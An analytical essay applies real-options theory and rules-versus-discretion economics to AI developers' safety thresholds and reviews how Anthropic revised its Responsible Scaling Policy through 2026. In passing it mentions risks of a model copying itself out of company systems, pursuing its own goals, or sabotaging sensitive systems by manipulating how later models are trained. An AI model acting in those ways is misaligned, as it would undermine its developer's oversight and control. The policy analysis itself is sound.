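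The cost can be uncertain as well. In the working-paper version, McDonald and Siegel (1982) give the example of a canal through Everglades National Park, where the cost includes the park's lost recreational value. When benefits and costs both change, the government should build once the ratio of benefits to costs is high enough. If each has a volatility of 20% and they move independently, the required ratio at a 4% payout rate rises from 2 to about 2.6. A developer deciding whether to release a model has a similar problem, because it is unsure of both the benefits and the harm.

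Option value also affects how much a firm should build. Pindyck (1986), in *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm*, a draft of a paper that appeared in 1988, considers a firm that can add capacity bit by bit but can never sell it. In one example, the firm would install 1.5 units if it knew that demand would stay constant, but should install only 0.67 if demand has 20% volatility. Uncertainty makes each unit more valuable because the firm can run it in good times and leave it idle in bad ones. A firm that considered only this effect would build 2.3 units, but uncertainty adds even more to the value of waiting to buy. Unlike the firms in the duopoly, Pindyck's firm has no rival to deter.

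A firm can act sooner if it can adjust afterwards. In *Production Flexibility and Investment under Uncertainty*, Hagspiel, Huisman and Kort (2009) compared a firm that could change its output after investing with one that had to keep producing a fixed amount. The flexible firm invested at a lower trigger, and the gap widened as uncertainty grew. By the same logic, a developer should require less evidence of safety before offering a model through its own servers than before publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer can add filters or cut off access on its own servers, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model.

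### A threshold that moves

The best policy in these models is a threshold: the firm decides in advance to invest only when value reaches a certain multiple of cost. This resembles a capability threshold, but the right multiple depends on volatility, the interest rate and the cost of waiting, and it stays constant if they do. If twice the cost is the right trigger at 20% volatility, a firm that keeps that trigger when volatility doubles to 40% invests at little more than half the right level. If better information cuts volatility to 10%, the same firm waits too long.

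A test showing that a model is safer than expected brings the developer closer to the trigger for release, but a discovery that the tests are unreliable raises the trigger itself. Anthropic made such a discovery about its quick biology tests in February 2026. Under real-options reasoning, that was a reason for more caution about release, even if Anthropic's best estimate of the danger had stayed the same.

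The trigger also changes if the opportunity has a deadline. McDonald and Siegel's constant multiple applies only to an option that never expires. On the last day, the firm can no longer wait, so it should invest if value exceeds cost by any amount.

Real-options theory supports holding back from irreversible steps, but it does not by itself support fixing the threshold in advance. The investor in these models can recalculate every day without doing worse, because the investor has no temptation to recalculate dishonestly. The case for a fixed threshold therefore depends on factors the models leave out, such as commercial pressure that distorts later judgement. A developer could also publish the formula for its threshold instead of a fixed number, so that the threshold adapts to new evidence.

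### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

AI developers face irreversible losses whether they move ahead or hold back. They cannot undo deaths from a weapon that a model helped someone build, and they cannot recall stolen or openly released weights. But a developer that holds back may permanently lose customers or its lead over rivals, and it cannot recover money spent on safeguards that prove unnecessary.

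Climate economists have debated a similar conflict for decades. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere so long that a society cannot quickly correct for emitting too much, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But cutting them requires expensive equipment, and the money cannot be recovered if warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes the case for early cuts as a "bad-news principle". After good news, a government can relax its limits on emissions, but after bad news it can do little about the gases already in the air. A "good news principle" applies to the equipment, because society would regret buying it if the harm turned out to be smaller than expected.

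Both principles apply to AI. A developer that restricts access to a model can loosen the restrictions after good news, but one that has published the weights cannot take them back after bad news. A developer that delays a model for a year also cannot recover that time if the model turns out to have been harmless.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, applied the trigger formula to a policy that would end 300,000 tons of yearly emissions at a cost of $2 billion. With no uncertainty, the government should adopt the policy once each ton of accumulated pollution does $16 of damage a year. At 20% volatility the trigger doubles to $32, and at 40% it is about $60. Here the irreversible step is the protective policy, so uncertainty is a reason to delay protection. The trigger is lower when pollution lasts longer. In the $32 case, 2% of the pollution disappears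 each year, and if none did, the trigger would be about $21.

People can therefore cite option value as a reason to delay either releasing a model or adopting costly safeguards. The balance depends partly on which loss lasts longer. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed the tension between the two effects. According to Pindyck's 2006 review, the net result depends on how quickly greenhouse gases dissipate, how quickly equipment wears out, and the expected benefit of cutting emissions. For AI, a stolen model may become less dangerous as defences improve, while a lead of a few months may disappear with a rival's next release. Nobody has measured either rate well enough to show which loss lasts longer.

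In several of the climate models Pindyck reviewed, the sunk cost of cutting emissions mattered more, so uncertainty favoured smaller early cuts, but these models left out catastrophes. A 1994 analysis by Harry Clarke and William Reed included a catastrophe that could happen at any moment and permanently destroy all welfare. The best policy was to pollute more if pollution did not affect the catastrophe's probability, because restraint would not reduce the risk, but to pollute less if pollution raised the probability steeply enough. A developer that believes others will soon release the same dangerous capability is assuming something close to the first case.

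Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel studied a catastrophe that occurs when pollution passes an unknown critical level, and found that the best policy was to keep pollution within a fixed range. Of the studies Pindyck reviews, theirs comes closest to supporting a fixed limit, and it could apply to AI if danger arrives abruptly at some unknown level of capability. Pindyck cautions that the catastrophe studies mostly assumed how severe the damage would be rather than inferring it from evidence. He concludes that research had not yet shown whether to cut emissions sharply or move slowly.

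Later work treats the two effects separately. *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) finds that the best response follows one environmental threshold and one economic threshold. Sims's *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* adds that a policy can be irreversible simply because politicians find it hard to change, and that this favours a less strict policy. A safety framework that a developer cannot amend has the same drawback. Making a threshold binding is itself an irreversible step, and it has a greater downside when the developer knows little about where the threshold should go, as with Anthropic's 2023 threshold for models that could copy themselves.

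### How rivals erode the value of waiting

The two-date example assumed that the benefits of release would still be there a period later. Suppose instead that a rival takes 60% of them while the developer tests. A safe model released after testing then yields only 4, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 4 = 3.24, less than the 4 from releasing now. The confidence in safety needed to justify immediate release falls from 98% to 89%, so a developer that is 90% sure should release without waiting.

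Waiting remains better as long as the developer would lose less than about half of the gain to the rival. If the developer is unsure whether the rival will move at all, it should wait unless it puts the chance of losing the 60% above 84%.

*Strategic investment under uncertainty* describes two simple ways to include competitors in the trigger formula. Entry that the firm expects raises the constant cost of waiting, much like a higher payout rate. At 20% volatility, increasing the payout rate from 4% to 10% lowers the trigger from 2 to 1.3 times cost. Entry that surprises the firm creates a risk that the project suddenly loses value. McDonald and Siegel showed that a risk of losing everything has the same effect as a higher interest rate. A 6% yearly risk of total loss would lower the trigger from 2 to about 1.6.

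These shortcuts treat rivals as a hazard, but rivals also decide when to invest. *Option Exercise Games* (Grenadier, 2002) modelled several firms responding to uncertain demand, each taking the others' plans as given. Competition eroded the value of waiting so much that firms invested almost as soon as the project broke even. Kerry Back and Dirk Paulsen objected in 2009 that Grenadier's firms in effect commit to their plans and do not react when a rival tries to invest first. If firms can react, competition can eliminate the value of waiting entirely.

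Competition can make firms delay investment as well as rush it. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Weeds (1999) studied two firms that could invest in competing research projects and found two kinds of equilibrium. In one, a firm invests early to pre-empt its rival, and competition reduces the value of waiting. In the other, both firms wait even longer than a single firm would, because each fears that its own investment would start a patent race. Two AI developers might hold back for the same reason, but only while each believes that the other will respond to a release.

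Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, found that rivalry can make uncertainty speed up investment, which it usually delays. When being first brings an advantage, the leader has to invest as soon as leading is as good as following, rather than wait for the most profitable moment, because otherwise its rival would go first. More uncertainty makes the follower wait longer, which gives the leader more time alone in the market and can make it worth investing sooner. The leader also invests earlier than is best for the two firms together, because it ignores the cost to its rival. If AI developers compete in this way, growing uncertainty about a model could make them release it sooner.

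When a developer loses a customer to a rival, the rival's model may serve that customer just as well. The developer can therefore have a good commercial reason to stop waiting even when the public has no good reason to want that.

### Where the analogy with investment fails

A firm can often estimate volatility from past prices, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. This matters because the trigger depends strongly on volatility. Pindyck noted in 1998 that economists' plausible estimates of volatility vary far more than their estimates of the discount rate. A developer that wanted to release a model could therefore justify almost any trigger by choosing its assumptions. Even the simple example depends on a probability that nobody can measure precisely. If the model has an 80% chance of being safe, releasing it now loses 2 on average, but at 99%, releasing it now gains 9.4 and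 is better than waiting.

The models also assume that information arrives with time. But while AI developers learn some things by testing a finished model, they learn others only by training a stronger one or seeing how the public uses it. Climate economists have met the same problem. Pindyck's review cites work by David Kelly and Charles Kolstad in which the chance to learn can justify higher emissions now, because a larger build-up of greenhouse gases reveals more about the damage they do.

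This weakens the case for delaying training more than the case for delaying release. In the two-date example with no rival, even a 9% chance that testing will settle whether the model is safe justifies waiting, because the possible loss is so large. That supports testing before release even when most tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic's laboratory trial in biology was. It does little to justify postponing a training run if nobody would learn anything in the meantime. A developer that can only learn from use could first release the model to a small group of users and keep the ability to withdraw it.

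Finally, the investor in these models both gets the gains and bears the losses, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people outside the company. Suppose the developer would bear only 5 of the 50 units of harm. Releasing now is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 to the developer, so it would not wait, although waiting is still worth twice as much to society as releasing. The developer waits voluntarily only if it bears at least 18% of the harm.

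## When is a fixed rule better than case-by-case judgement?

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) argues that a government can do harm by always choosing whatever is best at the time. In one example, the government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, but it will want to protect any houses built there. People who foresee this build houses, and the government then builds levees to protect them.

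Suppose a household gains 2 from living on a flood plain, a flood would do 8 of damage, and a levee costs 5. Once the house is there, the government should build the levee, because 5 is less than 8. The household keeps its 2 and taxpayers pay 5, so society is 3 worse off than if the land had stayed empty. If the government could bind itself never to build levees, the household would expect to lose 6 and would live somewhere else, so the government would never have to leave a house unprotected.

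Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan that is best today will no longer look best to the same decision-maker when the time comes to carry it out. The government in the example has the same goals as before and has learned nothing new about floods, but the household has already built. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would put less effort into inventing.

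Kydland and Prescott applied the argument to central banks. In their model, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected, so a central bank is always tempted to create a little more inflation than it promised. Workers and firms anticipate this, and the economy ends up with high inflation and no drop in unemployment. Kydland and Prescott concluded that even policymakers who are not "stupid or evil" should follow rules, because a policymaker who picks the best action in each new situation ignores how expecting that action changes what people do beforehand.

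### Why an AI developer may face the same problem

Something similar can happen inside an AI company. Suppose managers announce that they will not release a model until its misuse filters are ready. If the engineers expect the managers to release it anyway, they have less reason to finish the filters on time. On the planned release date, the managers may have a finished model without filters, and must choose between a risky launch and an expensive delay. If the engineers had believed the rule, they would have put more work into the filters months earlier. Anthropic says its RSP led it to build better biological filters, which fits this account, although the company is describing its own policy.

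A developer's priorities may shift between writing a threshold and reaching it. When the developer writes the threshold, the dangerous model is hypothetical and a promise to hold back is easy to make. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the company has paid for the training run, owes money for compute that it may not be able to cancel, and needs the revenue. Its employees have spent months on the model, and those who own shares gain from a launch. Rivals may be about to release something similar. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) stresses the pressure from rivals, who can undercut a company that spends money on safety. When one developer weakens its standards, others have a commercial reason to follow.

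*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that a company cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement. That is probably too strong. Anthropic voluntarily delayed training for six weeks, which suggests that commercial pressure does not always override safety, though such a short delay is weak evidence.

A developer may abandon a threshold because it has learned that the threshold was wrong or because it has given in to temptation, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which. A good rule would allow changes for the first reason but not the second.

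### A worked model of delegation

Economists study this trade-off as a delegation problem, in which one party writes a rule for another that knows more but has slightly different aims. The two parties can be the same company at different times.

Suppose the right scale of a project, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The rule-writer has to set the rule before anyone knows θ. The decision-maker will learn θ but will always want a scale of θ + b, where b is their bias. The loss is the square of the gap between the actual scale and θ, so an error twice as large is four times as bad.

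If the decision-maker has a free choice, every project is too large by b, and the loss is always b².

If the rule-writer fixes a number in advance, the best number is 0.5, and the loss is the average of (θ − 0.5)², which is 1/12, or about 0.083. Fixing the number removes the effect of the decision-maker's bias, b, but it also makes no use of what the decision-maker learns. Letting the decision-maker choose freely is better as long as b is below about 0.29.

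The rule-writer can also set a cap, c, and let the decision-maker choose any scale up to it. The cap makes no difference when θ is below c − b, and the loss in those cases is b². When θ is higher, the decision-maker chooses c. The project is then too large by b at one end of the range (θ = c − b) and too small by 1 − c at the other (θ = 1). Adding up the squared errors between those ends gives b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3, so the average loss is

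L(c) = b²(c − b) + b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3.

The derivative of this loss with respect to the cap c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. With that cap, the loss is b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3, which simplifies to b² − (4/3)b³.

| Bias (b) | Free choice | Fixed number | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.029 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

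A larger bias strengthens the case for a fixed number, because it increases the loss from free choice but not the loss from the fixed number. The case for free choice is stronger when circumstances are less predictable. If θ could be anywhere between 0 and 2, the loss from the fixed number would be 0.333, four times as much as before, while the loss from free choice with a bias of 0.4 would still be 0.160. The loss from the best cap would be 0.117.

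The cap does better than both the fixed number and free choice until b reaches 0.5, where it becomes the same as the fixed number. It works because a request below the cap reveals the right scale. If a decision-maker with a bias of 0.2 asks for 0.5, the right scale must be 0.3, and the rule-writer loses little by agreeing. The cap of 0.8 applies only when θ is above 0.6, and the right scale in those cases averages 0.8. Free choice is always wrong by 0.2 and the cap is never wrong by more than that, so the cap is at least as good for any θ between 0 and 1.

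Outside that range, the cap can do much worse than free choice. If the right scale were 1.5, the cap would lose 0.49 and free choice only 0.04. A 2.3% chance of such a case is enough to cancel the cap's whole advantage. A tight limit is therefore risky when a developer can't predict what situations it will face, which may be true even if it understands its own bias well.

The rule-writer in this example knows the odds of each θ. *Random Cap* (2026) drops that assumption and finds that the rule with the best guaranteed result is a cap drawn at random, provided that losses are quadratic and the bias is the same in every situation. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) lets the bias vary and finds that it can be better to offer a default, either a single action or a narrow range, alongside a random set of further options. Few companies would publish a safety policy with a random threshold, but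 these results show how much the case for a simple cap depends on knowing the odds.

A rule-writer can sometimes avoid the effects of bias by combining decisions. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) finds that when a decision-maker has the same bias on two projects, the best rule can be to fix their total scale and let the decision-maker choose the split. Someone who wants both projects to be larger by the same amount has no bias towards either one, so the split reflects what they have learned. If the right scales for the two projects are independent, fixing the total at 1 reduces the average loss per project to 0.042, however large the bias. A developer might similarly fix the total compute for its riskiest research and let managers divide it.

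### How general is the case for a cap?

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, reached a similar result for a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend. The person will also learn how badly they need the money, which nobody else can check. Removing every future choice would deal with the temptation but waste this information. Their solution always includes a minimum level of savings, with free choice above it for at least some people. No real need could justify very large requests to spend, so there is no reason to allow them.

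The same mathematics applies to a government that values public spending more than its citizens do, except that the minimum on savings becomes a cap on spending. The best limit is tighter when the temptation to spend is stronger.

A simple limit is the best rule only if larger needs do not become rare too quickly. Let β be the weight that the tempted person gives to the future, as a fraction of the weight they planned to give it. The condition is that a 1% larger need is at most (2 − β)/(1 − β) per cent less likely. That limit is 3% if β is 0.5 and 6% if β is 0.8, so the condition is easier to meet when temptation is mild. When it fails, a more complicated rule can do better, such as one that forbids a band of choices in the middle.

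Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* later corrected two of the original paper's other results and showed that the best arrangement can include "money burning", or deliberate waste, even for the person with the greatest need. Having to accept this waste discourages people with smaller needs from claiming a large one.

Amador and colleagues also assume that the person cannot break the limit and that nobody can verify the need. Research on escape clauses relaxes these assumptions.

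### Rules with an exit

An escape clause is a stated condition under which a decision-maker may set a rule aside, usually by accepting a penalty. In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model of one, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but it can override the banker if it accepts a penalty. After a small shock, overriding is not worth the penalty, so the banker keeps inflation low. After an extreme shock, the government would accept the penalty, so the banker departs from the low-inflation rule just enough to avoid being overruled.

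Letting a government override its central banker works only if doing so carries a real but moderate penalty. If there is no penalty, the banker has no independence, and if the penalty is ruinous, the government cannot respond to a disaster. An escape clause can also create the emergency it was meant for. When investors expect a government to abandon a fixed exchange rate under stress, they demand higher interest rates, which add to the stress. A developer's staff and investors might likewise prepare for a launch because they expect the company to use its escape clause.

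A rule can also allow exceptions that require proof. *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) assumes that the rule-writer can pay to check what the decision-maker knows. If the check is cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The decision-maker acts freely below the threshold, and can go above it only by asking for a check and then doing what the evidence supports. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes the same pattern in trade, where governments may choose any tariff below a negotiated cap but must show that their circumstances justify a higher one.

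Checks can greatly improve the rule in the worked example. Suppose b is 0.2 and an outsider can establish a project's right scale, θ, with a check that adds 0.01 to the loss. Keeping the existing cap of 0.8 and checking projects with θ above 0.9 only lowers the loss from 0.0293 to 0.0280. But the rule-writer could instead lower the cap to 0.1 and approve the right scale, after a check, whenever θ is above 0.2. The loss then falls to 0.0087, even though four projects in five need a check. If each check added more than 0.04, the loss under free choice, checks would not be worth using at all.

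A strict default with many exceptions makes sense when reliable evidence is easy to get. AI developers do not have such evidence for biological weapons, as Anthropic's inconclusive tests showed, so a rule that grants exceptions on proof is hard to operate there.

### How often do governments keep numerical limits?

The European Union has used numerical limits for longer than any AI company has. Its Stability and Growth Pact requires member states to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP and to hold public debt below 60% of GDP or reduce it steadily. Two other rules limit spending growth and the deficit adjusted for the economic cycle. The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* compares countries' actual figures with all four rules, ignoring the legal exceptions.

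From 1998 to 2021, countries complied in just over half of all cases. Those with low debt complied 67% of the time and those with very high debt 33%, so the limits had the least effect in the countries where they mattered most. Enforcement weakened early. In 2003 the Council, which represents the member governments, refused to step up proceedings against Germany and France, and a 2005 reform changed the rules.

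Compliance could also give a false impression of sound finances. More than 80% of member states met the deficit and debt rules in 2007, just before a financial crisis that greatly increased their debts. A strong economy had improved the headline figures while spending grew too fast. After a 2011 reform allowed countries to miss two of the targets by up to 0.5% of GDP, governments treated the margin for error as extra room to spend, and the typical overrun settled at about 0.5%.

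National limits have a similar record. Reuter's *National numerical fiscal rules* (2015) studied 23 rules in 11 EU countries and found that governments complied in only about half of the years. But the rules still affected policy, as countries that were over a limit tended to move back towards it. Reuter suggests that the limits served as a benchmark for policymakers and the public. His *When and why do countries break their national fiscal rules?* (2019) again found compliance of about 50%, this time across 51 rules, with better compliance for limits on a stock, such as total debt, than on a yearly flow. *Do National Fiscal Rules Support Numerical Compliance with EU Fiscal Rules?*, by Belu Manescu, Bova and colleagues, found that the mere presence of a national rule did not seem to improve compliance with the EU rules.

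The EU's newest escape clause shows how an exception to a fixed rule can grow. It lets countries exceed their spending limits by up to 1.5% of GDP over four years if the money goes to defence. By June 2026, seventeen countries had activated it, and the European Commission proposed letting them use part of the allowance for the energy transition. Pieter Hasekamp, who chairs the European Fiscal Board, said this "weakens credibility" because it implies that each new crisis can bring a new reading of the rules (Agence Europe, *European Fiscal Board criticises fiscal flexibility*). National budget watchdogs already doubted that countries would fully comply. In a survey for the EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026), just over a quarter expected their country to keep fully to its 2026 spending target.

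These limits had advantages over a developer's threshold, because governments agreed them by treaty and a deficit is far easier to measure than a dangerous capability. A company that writes and judges its own rule may well comply less than half the time. The pull towards the limit that Reuter found is also less useful for AI. A government that runs a deficit of 4% can return to 3% the following year, but a developer that crosses a threshold without safeguards may cause harm that it cannot reverse.

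### What if the company can rewrite the rule?

A rule that its author can rewrite may seem to bind nobody. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that when Anthropic revised its RSP in May 2025, no outside body could demand a justification. If so, a company's own threshold merely makes it harder to change course. That wouldn't stop a company that gives in to pressure, and it would be just as much of an obstacle to one with a good reason to change.

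The worked example shows when this objection succeeds. Suppose the bias is 0.2, the cap is 0.8, and the decision-maker can break the cap by accepting a penalty. If θ is 1, they want a scale of 1.2, so obeying the cap gives them a loss of 0.4², or 0.16. They break the cap whenever the loss from obeying it is greater than the penalty.

| Cost of breaking the cap | Share of cases in which they break it | Loss without that cost | Loss including that cost |
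|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.01 | 30% | 0.038 | 0.041 |
| 0.04 | 20% | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| 0.09 | 10% | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| 0.16 | 0% | 0.029 | 0.029 |

If the penalty for breaking the rule is only a transfer, such as a fine that benefits someone else, even a small one makes the rule better than free choice, which loses 0.040. If the penalty is pure waste, the objection is right about weak rules: below 0.09, the company would do better with no cap. Above 0.09 the cap is worth having, and at 0.16 it holds every time, so a finite penalty is enough if it is larger than the temptation to break the cap.

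A company that faces only a small penalty for breaking its rule can also set a looser one. If the penalty is 0.04, a cap of 1.0 is loose enough that the company never breaks it, and the loss is 0.035. That loss is lower than with no cap, and lower than with a cap of 0.8, which the company breaks one time in five, incurring the penalty each time. By this reasoning, a developer should not publish a stricter threshold than concern for its reputation will make it keep.

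Research on monetary policy also treats commitment as a matter of degree. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argue that governments hold back from strong commitments because breaking them has worse consequences. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, model a central bank that breaks its promises with a constant probability, which the public knows. They find that the bank gets most of the benefit of commitment even when its credibility is fairly low. In their model, broken promises do harm through the public's expectations, so the result applies to AI only where employees, customers or rivals change their behaviour because they believe a developer will keep to its threshold.

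A developer that rewrites a commitment could face resignations, lost customers, criticism or, where the law covers the promise, a fine. In later work, Lohmann calls such penalties audience costs and notes that some broken promises damage an institution's credibility while others pass almost unnoticed. The penalty therefore depends largely on whether outsiders can tell what has changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that without change logs or stated reasons, outsiders struggle to distinguish a developer that has learned something from one that has weakened its commitments.

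Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that were simple enough for everyone to notice a breach, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that new fiscal and monetary rules take effect only after two years. A two-year delay would be too long for AI, since the 2023 thresholds were out of date within about a year. But a delay of a few months would stop a company from loosening a threshold the same week a model reached it.

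## How have developers revised their thresholds, and why?

Anthropic published nine versions of its RSP between September 2023 and July 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of the changes and, for most of them, the reasons. Some revisions corrected mistakes or clarified ambiguous wording. Others relaxed requirements that Anthropic had just missed or expected to face soon.

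### The first two years

Anthropic's 2023 policy required every model to have the safeguards of its safety level. Anthropic wrote at the time that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models became too capable for its safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). According to GovAI, the policy made an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a rival scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe.

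Anthropic's promise to pause if it lacked the required safeguards was strict but incomplete. The company had described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, including their safeguards. It committed to writing the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below.

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also changed its tests of autonomous ability without amending the policy, which on one reading required an amendment. Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts, which could have made the models look weaker than they were. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

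Anthropic added this flexibility in version 2.0, released in October 2024. It doubled the interval between tests because the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than well. That reason is plausible, but a three-day delay did not by itself require adding three months. Anthropic also replaced its detailed list of ASL-3 measures with general standards and withdrew a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone trains another model on a stronger model's answers. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a comparison of the two texts, notes that the 2023 version aimed at "containment", which includes stopping a model from copying itself out of the company's systems, while the 2024 version covered only security.

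Other changes in version 2.0 made the policy stricter or corrected an error. Anthropic added its first AI R&D threshold. It also turned the threshold for models that could copy themselves into a "checkpoint", which prompts further testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold mainly as a placeholder while it learned more about the threat.

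In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy split the AI R&D threshold in two. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the higher, AI R&D-5, was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It dropped its promise to write each level's tests in advance, because dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels. Instead, it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

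Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in May 2025, amended one footnote about which insiders the ASL-3 security standard need not protect against. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's filters, and that few employees would be able to steal a model.

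Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time that same month. Its argument about insiders may be right, but it would have applied equally when Anthropic wrote the standard. The timing suggests that the difficulty of complying also mattered. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, thought that stopping technically skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available.

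### What version 3.0 removed and what it kept

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The main differences from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) are as follows.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pausing** | Anthropic will not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risk acceptable | No general promise to pause |
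| **Safeguards for more capable models** | Anthropic will meet higher ASLs itself | Anthropic recommends stronger safeguards for the whole industry |
| **AI R&D** | Two thresholds, with a written safety case at the lower one | One threshold, close to the old higher one |
| **Reporting** | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |
| **Existing safeguards** | ASL-3 | ASL-3 |

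One requirement that became a recommendation was security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks and dropped its references to cyber operations. GovAI found no explanation for this in the new policy. Anthropic added the risk that a model with access to sensitive systems might sabotage them, for example by manipulating how the company trains later models.

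Anthropic dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold just as its models were approaching it. On 10 February it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Version 3.0 of its policy, which removed the threshold, took effect two weeks later. Under the old policy, if a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic no longer promises to do this. However, it had already begun publishing sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and the new Risk Reports contain much of the same material.

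A Risk Report must assess the danger from Anthropic's public models and from any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must say whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also acknowledge when a model is dangerous, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. The old policy gave Anthropic no comparable way to announce that risk was high while continuing to build models.

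Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, but the company has allowed it more widely. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR examined Anthropic's argument in the first report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. A reviewer can therefore disagree in public, but the policy does not oblige Anthropic to change course in response. Two months later, version 3.2 of the policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand a review. The Trust had not used that power for the August 2026 report when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

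The Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic's list of public goals, is meant to preserve the pressure that the old thresholds put on staff. Anthropic says many of the goals require departments with separate managers to work together, and that a public target helps them do so. The company can change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken one merely because it is falling short. By April 2026 it had achieved two goals, which were to launch several ambitious security research projects and to write an internal report on data retention. Launching a project does not in itself improve security, and Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

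Some of Anthropic's commitments remained firm. It promises to maintain ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, although it does not guarantee that these protections will always defeat attackers who adapt. It keeps a channel for anonymous complaints, and about once a year it pays an outsider to check whether it followed its own procedures. It also promises to delay development in two situations that depend on what its competitors are doing.

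### Why did Anthropic drop the promise to pause?

Anthropic gave three main reasons for its revisions. Its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and political attention had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, a single company might be unable to build the safeguards that later models would need. The research organisation RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

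These problems make each other worse. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would provide clear evidence of danger, and that governments would respond and then help with safeguards no company could put in place by itself. If the evidence is unclear, governments have less reason to respond, and the company must meet the requirement alone. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 so loosely that compliance would be easy, but it thought this would undermine the policy's intent.

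Karnofsky also worried about incentives. If a company must pause once it declares that a model has crossed a threshold, it has a reason not to declare it. Suppose a pause would do the company 60 units of harm, while failing to respond to a real crossing would do it 100. The company gains from making the declaration only if it thinks the chance of a crossing is more than 60%. If the declaration did only 5 units of harm, the company would gain from making it at any chance above 5%.

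Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 fits this argument. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company determined it had met its remaining AI R&D threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. It might have been slower to reach that conclusion if it had then been required to pause, but a threshold with few consequences also does less to restrain the company.

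Karnofsky also objects to binding commitments more broadly, because he thinks developers do not yet know enough to choose them well. A badly chosen rule can lead safety staff to work on the wrong things. He agrees with the company that the RSP improved its defences against misuse, but he is less sure that it improved security. The ASL-3 standard focused effort on preventing model theft, which may have displaced many small improvements that would have made the company safer overall.

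Karnofsky also acknowledged that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that within two years its models would reach thresholds that, under the old policy, required protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without a pause or a slowdown nearly as severe, and he did not think Anthropic should do either alone. Anthropic therefore adopted version 3.0 partly to remove the requirement before it took effect.

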